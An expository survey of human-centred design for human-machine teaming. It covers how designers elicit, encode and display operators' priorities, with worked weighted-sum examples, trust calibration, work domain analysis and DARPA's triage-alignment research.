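# Human-centred design for human-machine teaming: finding operators' priorities and building transparent interfaces

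## What a designer must find out, encode and show

In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines work together on a task, and each depends on what the other does. Examples include an air traffic controller working with a program that proposes flight paths, and a medic working with a system that ranks casualties for treatment. The operator is the person who works with the machine during the task and is responsible for the decision. Usually the machine makes recommendations that the operator accepts or rejects, but sometimes the operator hands part of the work over to it entirely.

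*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, places teaming between two more familiar arrangements. In human-machine interaction, a person makes the decisions through an interface and the machine has little autonomy. An autonomous system runs with little human involvement. In this scheme, a team is a close collaboration in which people are heavily involved and the machine has low to medium autonomy.

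Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a "teammate". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a committee that advises the US military on research, counts an AI system as a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently with the others. By this definition, a map is not a team member, even if a soldier relies on it heavily. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the word "teammate" overstates what machines can do and will mislead users. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances". In the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the committee considers his objection and keeps the word, but denies that it makes the machine humanlike or gives it equal authority. The two sides largely agree about authority. Most researchers think the human should be in charge, partly because people carry the legal and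 moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they stay engaged.

Human-centred design is the older and broader of the two ideas. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) defines it as an approach that makes interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics. Under the standard, which ISO confirmed in 2025, designers should base a system on an explicit understanding of its users, their tasks and their surroundings, involve users throughout, and test and revise the system with them. The standard also has a clause on resolving trade-offs between user requirements, which is the design team's job. But once a machine gives advice, trade-offs arise again in every case it handles, and somebody must decide beforehand how it will make them.

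### Two vehicles

Suppose an officer must send one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. Each vehicle has a score from 0 to 100 for travel time, fuel, and how easily other parties could discover it. Lower is better on all three. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used these measures in a laboratory task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, but the scores below are invented.

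| | Time | Discoverability | Fuel | Total at weights 80/10/10 | Total at weights 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 20 | 70 | 50 | 28 | 46 |
| Vehicle B | 50 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 36 |

A weight is a number that sets how much one objective counts against the others in a decision. The machine multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results to get a weighted sum. With 80 per cent of the weight on time and 10 on each of the others, A's total is 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 28. B's total is 46, so A wins with the lower total. With weights of 40, 40 and 20, A's total is 46 and B's is 36, so B wins, even though the vehicles' speed, visibility and fuel use have not changed.

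A is 30 points better than B on time, 50 points worse on discoverability and 10 points worse on fuel. So A wins whenever 30 times the weight on time exceeds 50 times the weight on discoverability plus 10 times the weight on fuel. If discoverability and fuel share the remaining weight equally, the two vehicles tie at 40 points when time has a weight of 50 per cent. At 45 per cent B wins, although time still has much more weight than either of the other objectives. An officer who tells a designer only that "time matters most" has therefore not said enough to determine which vehicle the machine should recommend.

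The designer must find out the officer's value structure, which is the set of things a person cares about within a task and how they trade one against another. Here it consists of three objectives and three weights. Real value structures are messier, and a weighted sum captures only some of them. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK officials choosing between options with conflicting objectives, warns that in this kind of sum a good score on one criterion can make up for a poor score on another, which may be wrong for the task. If the officer will never accept a discoverability above 60, A should be ruled out regardless of the weight on time. The guide's remedy is to set an absolute limit first and apply the weights only to the options that meet it.

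The effect of a weight also depends on the scale it multiplies. If a designer changes the time scale so that the same difference in journey time covers twice as many points, time counts for twice as much even though its weight is unchanged. Another piece of UK guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, therefore has people consider both the importance of each criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it. Adding the weighted scores also assumes that the value of a saved minute does not depend on how visible the vehicle is, which looks doubtful on a mission where discovery means losing the vehicle.

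### Wrong facts and wrong priorities

The machine's advice that the officer send A, based on weights of 80/10/10, could be bad for two different reasons.

The machine might have missed a flooded road that adds 30 points to A's travel time. A's true total is then 52, so B should go, and the machine has made a factual error. Or the road might be dry and every score right, but on this mission the officer cares as much about staying hidden as about arriving early, and would set the weights at 40/40/20. B should go in this case too, but here the machine has made a priority error. A display that gives only the advice and the two totals would show "send A, 28 against 46" in both cases.

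To catch the flood, the officer needs to see the score the machine used for A's travel time, the conditions that went into it, and an independent view of the road, such as a map or a weather report. The weights determine which scores an officer with only seconds to spare should check. At 80/10/10, a missed delay worth more than 22.5 points on A's travel-time score would reverse the advice. A mistake about A's discoverability could not, because even the worst possible score would add only 3 points to the total. At 40/40/20, the advice is to send B by a margin of 10 points, and an error of a little over 25 points in either vehicle's discoverability score could reverse it.

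None of this checking exposes a priority error. The officer could verify every score on the screen, find them all correct, and still send the wrong vehicle. To spot the error, the officer needs to see the weights or something from which to work them out. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) makes a similar division between showing the features that a machine scores, with their relative weights, and demonstrating how the machine behaves in well-chosen situations. For the two vehicles, the display could print 80/10/10 beside the scores. Or it could tell the officer that the machine would still choose A if A had the worst possible scores for both discoverability and fuel, since the total would rise only to 36. An officer who is worried about being seen would probably find the demonstration more alarming than the percentages. Sanneman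 and Shah point out that people may understand every weight and still be unable to work out what plan follows from them.

The officer also needs a firm enough view of what matters on this mission to compare it with the machine's weights, and no display can supply that view.

The UK guide on decision analysis makes the same division. Subject experts advise on how each option performs, using objective evidence as far as possible, and in that role they should not express preferences. A separate group of people supplies the preferences. The rule is sensible, but performance and preference are not always easy to separate. Where a criterion has no scale of measurement, the guide allows people to rate the options directly, but it warns that such ratings mix the two. For example, a discoverability score of 70 might be an estimate from sensor data, or it might be an experienced officer's judgement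 of how bad A's exposure would be. In the second case, the score is presented as fact but already reflects some of that officer's priorities.

Good advice does not prove that the priorities match, either. Suppose the officer's weights are 40/40/20, which makes B the right choice, while the machine uses 80/10/10 and also misreads A's travel time as 50. Its totals are 52 for A and 46 for B, and it recommends B. The two errors together produce the correct answer, so the officer has no reason to suspect either. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) studies how to build an efficient test of whether a machine's objectives match a person's, assuming that a weighted sum of shared features can describe what the person wants.

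### Trust and reliance

Operators seldom have time to check scores and weights case by case, so they fall back on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much later work takes its vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the machine's advice or delegating to it. Trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, and then not have the time to engage it.

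Trust is calibrated when it is high where the machine performs well and low where it does not. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse and distrust to disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley introduced in *Humans and Automation* in 1997. They used misuse to mean over-reliance of any kind, including failing to monitor an automated process. For a machine that offers advice one decision at a time, Tatasciore and colleagues use narrower definitions, in which misuse is accepting wrong advice and disuse is rejecting correct advice.

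Outside the laboratory, operators have both relied too much on automation and rejected it. Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

The narrow meanings are easier to work with because a researcher can measure them. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Neither is much use alone, since an operator who accepts all advice has a perfect hit rate but a correct rejection rate of zero. Calculating either rate also requires knowing which advice was correct. This is easy enough to establish afterwards when the error involves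 a flooded road. In a priority error, however, the advice is wrong only according to a particular set of weights, so the rates depend on whose weights the researcher uses.

An operator can also trust only part of a machine, which Lee and See call functional specificity. The officer might reasonably trust the machine's fuel figures but doubt its weights. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which trust can rest: the machine's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how its algorithms work) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A record of accurate travel times is evidence about performance, but not much evidence about whether the machine was built to put speed above concealment. These categories match factual and priority errors only roughly, since weights are part of an algorithm and also express its designers' intent. Still, they suggest how a long run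 of accurate scores could lead an officer to trust a machine more than its priorities deserve.

### The designer's three jobs, and four views of them

The designer must first elicit a person's priorities by asking, testing or observing. This has to identify the objectives as well as their weights, because no setting of the three weights above will protect bystanders if their protection was never listed as an objective. The designer must then encode the priorities in a form the machine can act on, such as a weighted sum, a set of hard limits or a mixture of the two. Finally, the designer must build a transparent display, meaning one that shows the machine's goals, reasoning and expected results clearly enough for the operator to accept its good advice and reject the bad.

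If designers elicit and encode operators' priorities well, the result is value alignment in a limited sense. Bhat (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, uses the term for how closely the robot's and human's goals match during a task, not for alignment with human values in general. Even this narrower idea is unsettled, since the National Academies' committee says that effective teammates need aligned goals but concedes that the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear.

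There are four competing views on how to do these jobs. The first is that the priorities lie in the work, so designers should find them by studying the task, its purposes and its constraints. The second is that designers must measure each operator's priorities and fit the machine to the individual, because experts disagree about the same hard case. The third, held by many roboticists, is that the machine should learn the priorities from what the operator does instead of from a questionnaire, and adjust the weight it gives each one as the work goes on. The fourth is that no set of weights will be right for every case, so the machine should show its reasoning and leave the judgement to the operator.

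In practice, designers mix these views, but the views differ on four questions. Are people's priorities stable enough to measure, or do their answers change with how the question is asked? Do operators trust a machine more when it shares their priorities, and does it deserve that trust? Do transparent displays help operators reject bad advice, or do they mostly make all advice more persuasive? And whose priorities should the machine follow? If the officer would weight the mission 40/40/20 and headquarters would weight it 80/10/10, the two weightings favour different vehicles, and only one vehicle can be sent.

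## The view that priorities lie in the work and are found by studying it

Cognitive engineers, who design systems around the way people think at work, like to study the work before there is a machine. They argue that operators do not choose most of the priorities in their tasks. An officer who sends a vehicle to search an area has orders that set the purpose, traffic and airspace rules written by others, and limited fuel. Another officer taking over the shift would face the same constraints. A designer who asks officers what they prefer without studying the work will waste time rediscovering what the manuals and accident reports already contain, and may miss what officers take too much for granted to mention.

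Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) argue in *Work Domain Analysis* that in highly automated systems, computers handle the routine and people deal with events that nobody foresaw, so written procedures don't cover the situations where operators need help. Operators can still improvise safely if they know the objectives they must meet and the resources they have. One example is a household that needs its income to exceed its expenses by $500 a week. In ordinary weeks it follows rules of thumb, such as spending no more than $100 on groceries and $80 on recreation. When a medical bill arrives, those rules no longer work, but the household can use the $500 target to work out how much to cut. A machine programmed with only the rules of thumb would still approve $100 of groceries.

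### Interviews about hard cases

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for working out the decisions people make in a job and the cues, goals and strategies behind them. People often give textbook answers when asked directly. In the Critical Decision Method, the interviewer instead asks an expert to recall one difficult or unusual incident from their work, then goes back through it to find out what the expert noticed, what the options were and why the expert chose one of them. For example, an officer who says that staying hidden always comes first may remember a night when the faster vehicle took an exposed road to reach someone who was bleeding.

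In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) turned this kind of interview into a procedure for engineering projects. They wrote it at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, with a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The interview lasts 90 minutes. In the first 30, the interviewer describes the planned machine, asks which of the expert's main tasks are hardest to think through, and finds out how the expert uses existing automation. The interviewer then asks for a past incident, such as a time when communications were poor or it was difficult to choose between options.

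A full Critical Decision Method interview can take an hour to cover one incident. McDermott and colleagues cut it to a quick probe and let interviewers skip it when time is short. Skipping it is probably a mistake for a designer looking for priorities, because trade-offs are most likely to show in hard choices between options.

McDermott and colleagues use the remaining 60 minutes for what they call a knowledge audit. The interviewer asks what the machine should tell the expert as it works, when the expert last had to improvise, and what a robot team member should not do. The interviewer also listens for the criteria people use to compare plans and for who decides which goals come first. McDermott and colleagues set a minimum of three to five experts per role but recommend more. A system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager therefore needs at least nine interviews.

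The team then sorts the experts' statements under themes, such as directability, which is how easily people can redirect the machine's activities and priorities. One army planner, for example, wanted to override a route analysis because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. The team writes requirements from statements like this, either by starting from the quotations or by making a general requirement specific. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that operators must be able to redirect the machine's tasks became two specific ones, that they can change its scan pattern and that they can step in if it starts to close the dome.

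Several of the general requirements are about priorities. Operators must be able to set and change the machine's priorities, enter informal ones, and describe their constraints in enough detail. The MITRE team tried its evaluation questions on a prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles. Users could select "soft" constraints, meaning preferences the software would try to respect, but the team found that the display needed to show more clearly why the software could not meet them.

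The requirements summarise research on automation that McDermott and colleagues collected in a literature search in 2016 and 2017. They establish that an operator needs some control over priorities, but not what the priorities are or how the machine should trade one against another before the operator intervenes.

### Mapping the work domain

Work domain analysis goes further towards an answer. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed its main ideas in studies of industrial plants, Kim Vicente extended them, and Naikar and colleagues turned them into a step-by-step method. It describes the conditions under which people act, instead of the actions themselves as ordinary task analysis does. For example, a record of how a family enters its house will probably list only the front door, but a plan of the doors and windows also shows other ways in if they forget their keys.

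The analyst arranges these conditions in an abstraction hierarchy, usually with five levels. The level above an entry shows why it is there, and the level below shows how the system achieves it. In *The Application of Work Domain Analysis to Defining Australia's Air Combat Capability*, Treadwell and Naikar (2014) filled in a hierarchy for the country's combat aircraft. The table shortens their entries and gives only a few examples for the bottom two levels.

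| Level | What it contains | Entries for Australia's air combat system |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | Why the system exists, and the limits its surroundings impose | Protect Australia from attack through the ability to use lethal force from the air, within law and ethics and at minimum risk to aircraft and crew |
| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress and allocating resources | Impedability (making a target ineffective), knowledge, safety, humanity (preserving civilians and their infrastructure), resource efficiency |
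| Purpose-related functions | What the system must be able to do | Destruction, disablement, collecting and sharing information, self-protection, piloting, survival assistance |
| Object-related processes | What the equipment can do | Sensing, missile threat warning, ejection |
| Physical objects | The equipment | Radar, missile warning receiver, ejection system |

Reading upwards from the bottom right, an ejection system allows ejection, which is part of survival assistance, which serves safety.

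The second level matters most for priorities. Naikar and colleagues say its criteria can be used to measure how well the system is achieving its purposes and to decide how to divide resources among its functions. The links between levels also show where values conflict, because one function usually affects several of them. For example, cooking at home saves a family money but adds to its chores. A commander who disables a target instead of destroying it may spare nearby civilians, but the target may soon be working again.

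The method has nine steps. Analysts first establish the purpose of the analysis, the time and money available, and the system's boundary. They then judge whether physical laws or people's intentions mainly govern the system's behaviour, and list their sources of information. They build the hierarchy three times, first from documents and other existing material, then with observations, walkthroughs and interviews, and then in review with experts. Finally, they validate it, for example by checking whether it can account for real incidents.

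The boundary of a work domain can be hard to define. Burns, Bryant and Chalmers (2005), in *Boundary, Purpose, and Values in Work-Domain Models*, applied the method to command and control on a Canadian frigate. A nuclear power plant is almost a closed system, but Naikar and colleagues report that the frigate team found a naval system's boundaries very difficult or even impossible to define, and recommended making such analyses as broad as possible. Limited time and staff can force a narrower analysis, however. Treadwell and Naikar left out training facilities and mission planning centres for this reason. In the search example, an analyst who includes only the officer and the two vehicles could easily miss the people who live along the road.

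### People who never operate the machine

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, is meant to prevent that omission. It distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Designers work out conceptually who these people are and which of their values are at stake, study them through interviews, surveys or observation, and examine how technical features help or harm those values. They move back and forth between these three kinds of enquiry. If residents along the search route object to a vehicle filming their homes, privacy becomes an objective, which designers might have missed if they had interviewed only officers.

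IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, builds similar ideas into an engineering process. The project team describes how the system will operate and identifies its stakeholders. It then draws out their values by asking about the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it involves. The team ranks the values, turns them into requirements that engineers can trace to design features, and assesses the risks to those values. This process gives an organisation a record of whom it consulted and what it put first, but cannot guarantee that the ranking is good.

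Pfister (2025), in *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that the MITRE recommendations lack a clear process for specifying teaming that is both effective and ethical. The ethical concern starts with operators, because a machine that adapts to a tired worker has to collect data about that worker, such as heart rate, and an employer could use the same data to judge performance. Pfister therefore plans to gather the values of workers and managers while a project's requirements are still being written, and to check that the running system respects them. Because this is a plan for doctoral research, its case that the gap exists is more convincing than its proposed solution.

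### Trying the analysis out in a cockpit

Interviews and documents still depend on someone remembering to mention what matters, so the PRODEC method adds simulation. Its name combines "procedural", for experts' accounts of how a mission unfolds, and "declarative", for the description of the functions and equipment involved. *The machine as a partner* describes how PRODEC was used in MOHICAN, a French project on a virtual assistant for fighter pilots.

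The project team began with three fighter pilots' stories, which it turned into mission timelines. It found three processes that run throughout a flight, such as piloting, and eight that start only when needed, such as avoiding ground threats. From these it identified 21 functions and proposed which ones the pilot and the assistant should each perform. It then put the assistant into a combat flight simulator and ran five rounds of missions with the three pilots, each lasting about an hour. The missions got harder each round, with more threats, targets that were more difficult to identify, and less spare time and fuel. After each round, the team compared what the pilots had done with what it had expected from the task analysis, and revised the analysis and the assistant.

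The first round showed that the pilots needed the assistant to remind them of the safe altitude and heading, a function the earlier analysis had missed. The team added it to the next version. The pilots trusted the assistant with this job in undemanding conditions, but their trust fell sharply when the scenario became harder and took up more of their attention. The team later gave the assistant a running estimate of the pilot's workload, based on the pilot's activity and the state of the simulation.

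This result is evidence both for and against the view that priorities lie in the work. Studying the work exposed the missing reminder, but only once people were doing the work. Three expert pilots had already described their missions in interviews, forms and group sessions without revealing it. The evidence is also weak, since the study had only three pilots and did not compare the assistant with one designed by another method. It supports adding simulation to interviews more than it supports PRODEC in particular.

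The project also had expert pilots judge crews on whether they completed the mission, how well they managed fuel and time, and how much risk they took. A pilot who flies wide of a threat takes less risk but uses more fuel, so a machine needs more than a list of criteria to advise on that choice.

### Turning words into weights

Decision analysts have a standard method, swing weighting, for turning such a list into numbers. Before using it, the designer has to remove overlapping entries. Naikar and colleagues note that some analysts enter safety as a purpose and others as a value, and they accept either choice. A designer who gave separate weights to "safety" from one level and "minimise injuries" from another would count the same injuries twice.

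In the two-vehicle example, if the time scale runs from 30 minutes (a score of 0) to 130 minutes (a score of 100), each point is one minute, so A takes 50 minutes and B takes 80. The designer asks the officer to imagine a vehicle with the worst score on every objective, and to choose one objective to move from worst to best. The officer picks time, and the designer gives that swing 100 points. The officer then rates the other swings against it, giving 75 points to discoverability and 25 to fuel. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for time, 0.375 for discoverability and 0.125 for fuel.

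A's total is 0.5 × 20 + 0.375 × 70 + 0.125 × 50 = 42.5. B's is 0.5 × 50 + 0.375 × 20 + 0.125 × 40 = 37.5. Lower is better, so the machine recommends B.

The points also imply exchange rates that the designer can check. Here, going from the most to the least discoverable vehicle is worth 75 minutes of travel. If the officer would wait only an hour for that improvement, discoverability should get 60 points. B would still win, but only narrowly, because the two vehicles tie when discoverability gets 55 points.

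Now suppose better information rules out any journey longer than 80 minutes, and the designer shortens the time scale to run from 30 to 80, halving its range. A's 50 minutes now score 40, and B's 80 minutes score 100. If every minute is worth as much to the officer as before, the full swing in time is worth only 50 points. The ratio becomes 50 to 75 to 25, and the weights 0.333, 0.5 and 0.167.

| | Total for A | Total for B | Advice |
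|---|---|---|---|
| Original time scale, original weights | 42.5 | 37.5 | Send B |
| Halved time scale, original weights | 52.5 | 62.5 | Send A |
| Halved time scale, corrected weights | 56.7 | 50 | Send B |

The middle row shows a priority error that the designer introduced. The advice changed even though both vehicles stayed the same and the officer did not change their mind.

This is why asking "How important is time?" misleads. The officer would give the same answer before and after the change of scale, although the correct weight for time falls from a half to a third. Even when arriving quickly is a matter of life and death, time should hardly affect which vehicle goes if all the available ones would arrive within two minutes of each other. A weight measures the value of a particular range, and people asked about importance in general usually have no range in mind, or have one that the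 designer does not know about. Swing weighting fixes the range, but it does not ensure that the officer would say 75 again next week.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Some priorities cannot be expressed as weights, however carefully the designer asks about them. Naikar and colleagues contrast two criteria a household might adopt. A family whose income must exceed its expenses by $500 a week can spend whatever is left after saving the $500, whereas a family that must minimise expenses has to keep saving.

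The officer's limit on discoverability, 60 in the earlier example, is like the $500. Below it, a score of 5 may be no more useful than a score of 55. But with the original swing weights, the machine would accept up to 37 minutes of delay to lower the score from 55 to 5. Without the limit as a separate rule, it would also accept a vehicle with A's discoverability of 70 and perfect scores for time and fuel, because that vehicle's total of 26.25 would easily beat B's.

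Other limits concern what the machine is allowed to do. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, propose a table for dividing tasks between people and machines. For each task and role, the designer considers whether a team member is competent and willing, and whether outside conditions allow it to act. Those conditions include permissions, so the designer can bar a machine from deciding whom to rescue even if it is able to. They tried the table in two paired interviews and a focus group of five experts, which is enough to find out whether people can use it, but not whether it leads to better teams.

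They also give an example of a preference that depends on the situation. Someone may insist on carrying a light object alone but welcome a robot's help with a heavy one. No single weight on "working with the robot" could capture this. Similarly, an officer might care a lot about discoverability by day but very little in thick fog.

A designer can store different weights for day and fog, with a rule for switching between them, or let the officer reset the weights, as the MITRE requirements suggest. Resetting them takes time the officer may not have. Switching rules require the designer to foresee the situations, and cognitive engineers started from the premise that the most dangerous ones can't be foreseen. This helps explain why many of them put more effort into displays that show operators the limits of the work than into better weights. Naikar's *Cognitive Work Analysis* reviews how the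 approach has been used to design such displays and to design teams.

### One model, several experts

The main objection to this approach is that a single model of the work can hide disagreement among the people who do it. Treadwell and Naikar built their hierarchy mainly from doctrine, policy papers, manuals and websites, and took the perspective of Air Force Headquarters. Three experienced staff from headquarters and the Air Power Development Centre reviewed three of its five levels and changed only two labels.

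The model may have been right, but few reviewers would cross out words like "safety" and "humanity" in any case. Two pilots could both approve the list and still disagree about how much danger a crew should accept to spare a block of flats, and a review of the headings would not reveal that disagreement. The documents cannot settle it either. Treadwell and Naikar acknowledge that manuals and experts tend to describe how people do the work, or should do it, and seldom explain why, so analysts have to supply some of the reasons themselves.

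The MITRE procedure has a similar risk. The team interviews several people in each role, which keeps one person's experience from dominating, but it then groups similar quotations and writes a single requirement from each group. The suggested format for a requirement begins "As a planner, I want", which makes it hard to record that planners want different things.

Defenders of work analysis can reply that the hierarchy gives experts a shared model of what is at stake, which each of them can then weight separately. Donohoo, Chisholm and Barles, in *Pragmatic Expert Elicitation for Defence Capability Analysis*, describe panels of military experts who work through a hierarchy of questions together, and they consider it essential to capture each person's answers. Analysts can also build more than one model, an option Naikar tells them to consider in a later version of the method. Naikar and colleagues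 also cite studies in which workers took different routes through the same problem, and one model of the domain covered all the routes.

The reply is convincing about objectives. People who disagree about a trade-off usually agree on what they are trading, and a common list makes the disagreement easier to find. The reply is less convincing about weights, because those studies traced how workers reasoned through a problem and did not show that one set of priorities would suit them all. Suppose a second officer accepts the same three objectives and the same scales, but gives discoverability 50 points instead of 75. The options tie at 55, so this officer's weights favour A. If the designer averages the two officers' answers to 62.5, the machine will recommend B to both, and the second officer will have no way of telling that a colleague's priorities changed the recommendation.

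## The view that priorities differ between experts and must be measured person by person

One remedy for the second officer's problem is to store each officer's priorities separately instead of averaging them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, based its In the Moment programme on this idea. DARPA announced the programme in March 2022 and began with battlefield triage, deciding whom to treat first when there are more casualties than the medics can handle.

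### Decisions without an answer key

DARPA's call for applications, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines decisions as difficult when trusted decision-makers often disagree, no right answer exists, and time pressure, scarce resources and conflicting values complicate the choice. Engineers normally test an AI system against agreed answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. But two experienced surgeons with the same two casualties may disagree about whom to treat first, so an answer key for triage would mostly reflect the priorities of the surgeon who wrote it.

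Some of this disagreement would remain even if the surgeons agreed on every medical fact. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, divide a triage decision into the probability that a patient needs emergency care and how bad it is to miss an emergency relative to sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose two clinicians both put the probability at 15 per cent. One thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, and so should refer anyone whose probability is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. The other thinks it is five times as bad, which raises the threshold to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent. Only the first clinician sends the patient to hospital. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is correct everywhere, since different ratios may be reasonable in a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic. *Systematic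 Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that extensive research has not produced a consensus on how to weigh values in triage.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposes evaluating machine decisions without an answer key, using a method borrowed from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the spread of outlines that experts have drawn. For decisions, trusted people and the machine would face the same scenarios, and researchers would check where the machine's responses fall among the human ones.

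The machine also has to be adjustable, because a commander's intentions can change mid-mission. The developers of a self-driving car, by contrast, can fix how much risk it takes in advance because the rules of the road seldom change. DARPA gives the example of a senior trauma surgeon who runs a field hospital and would probably be held responsible for any decision an automated system made there. It argues that the surgeon would need the system to closely match their own way of deciding before delegating to it. DARPA is interested in machines that act without a person approving each choice, so the surgeon would have to find any error in the system's priorities beforehand.

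The argument depends on experts disagreeing because their priorities differ, but they might instead disagree because one is better trained or noticed a wound that the other missed. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* therefore defines a key attribute as something other than competence and expertise that shapes an expert's hard decisions.

The programme's earliest evidence does not separate differences in priorities from differences in knowledge very well. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes a first study in which ten people worked through three triage scenarios and their answers fell into distinct clusters. *An Approach for Visualizing Comparison of Human and AI Decision-Making* (Phillips, Tanaka and Woods) describes what appears to be the same exercise and reports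 that five of the ten had no medical training, which could explain the clusters as easily as differing priorities could.

### Choosing the attributes

A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone makes hard choices, such as prioritising the number of lives saved. Phillips and colleagues at Soar Technology drew up a list of five attributes with one expert, a former NATO Force Surgeon who had helped write the US Army's original doctrine on combat casualty care. The attributes, each on a scale from 1 to 10, included willingness to withdraw care and willingness to depart from policy.

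In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) chose six attributes based on the research literature and cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts.

| Attribute | Someone high on it | Someone low on it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when this wastes time or effort | Makes exceptions when a rule leads to a worse outcome |
| Fairness | Treats patients alike whatever their group, identity or past actions | Favours friends, their own group or people of high status |
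| Risk aversion | Prefers a narrow range of outcomes, even if the expected result is somewhat worse | Takes a gamble for a better result |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients | Switches to new patients if that would do more good |
| Moral desert | Favours people who were hurt helping others or were not to blame | Ignores patients' conduct |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even by withholding care from some | Lets loyalty, kindness or personal feeling outweigh the numbers |

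These attributes overlap. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, rules out favouring patients for their past actions, but moral desert requires doing so, so nobody could be fully committed to both. A designer who treats the attributes as independent settings can ask the machine for a contradictory combination.

Other teams in the programme have used different lists of attributes. Cohn and colleagues concentrated on two, the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives and the priority given to survivors' quality of life. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, uses four: merit focus, which is close to moral desert; affiliation focus, the tendency to favour patients connected with one's own unit; concern for personal safety; and the choice between searching for more casualties and staying with those already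 found. In 2025 DARPA said that no standard set existed and invited companies to look for attributes that predict trust. If a medic's decisions depend on patients' ages and age is not on the list, the medic's profile will omit that priority or record it as a different one.

### Writing and scoring probes

Researchers measure attributes with probes, short scenarios that usually end in a forced choice. DARPA wanted no more than a few hundred questions for each field of work, because it hoped service members would one day use probes to tune a machine before accepting it.

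*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an army medic treating casualties after an attack on a remote base, under rules that require equal treatment of Americans and non-Americans. Patient A is a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries, and Patient B is an enemy with a severe puncture wound to the thigh. Treating A first scores 100 for ingroup bias, and treating B first scores 10.

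The probe measures ingroup bias only if the injuries do not decide the choice. A medic who chooses A because internal bleeding seems more dangerous still scores 100 for ingroup bias. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried out DARPA's methods on British medics in October 2025, and its *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes this attribute as a preference between patients with comparable injuries. Cohn and colleagues added a standard estimate of injury severity to their scenarios so participants could see the trade-off without guessing each patient's condition.

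A single question can also mix two priorities. Hu and colleagues ask what an ambulance worker with room for one patient should do after loading an armed robber and then learning that the shop clerk the robber shot is in equally serious condition. Transporting the robber counts as high continuing care. But someone who values continuing care highly might still unload the robber because of the shooting, and would wrongly receive a low score for it.

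Scoring the options takes judgement too. For Hu and colleagues' set of 62 scenarios, whoever wrote a scenario labelled its options high or low, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. Adams and colleagues used a finer scale of 0 to 100. In a probe from Cohn and colleagues about saving the most lives, the medic chooses from five courses of action. All these methods assume that the scorer knows what a choice shows about the person making it.

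### Storing a profile as a distribution

Suppose two medics answer ten probes whose options are scored from 0 to 100. One picks an option near 50 every time, while the other picks 0 five times and 100 five times. Both average about 50, but a machine that always chose options near 50 would match only the first medic.

Cohn and colleagues therefore store the whole pattern of a person's scores as a probability distribution. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump over each score and adds the humps into one curve. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at x is (1/nh) ΣK((x − xᵢ)/h), where K is the shape of the hump, often a bell curve, and h is its width. The steadier medic's curve has one peak near 50, and the other medic's has a peak at each end. The width matters a great deal when there are few answers, because very narrow humps turn every answer into its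 own peak and very wide ones make the two medics' curves look alike.

The team switched from single-number targets to distributions because of a small internal test. With single numbers, alignment scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for machines whose decisions the team had designed to match the target perfectly, whereas distributions spread the scores out.

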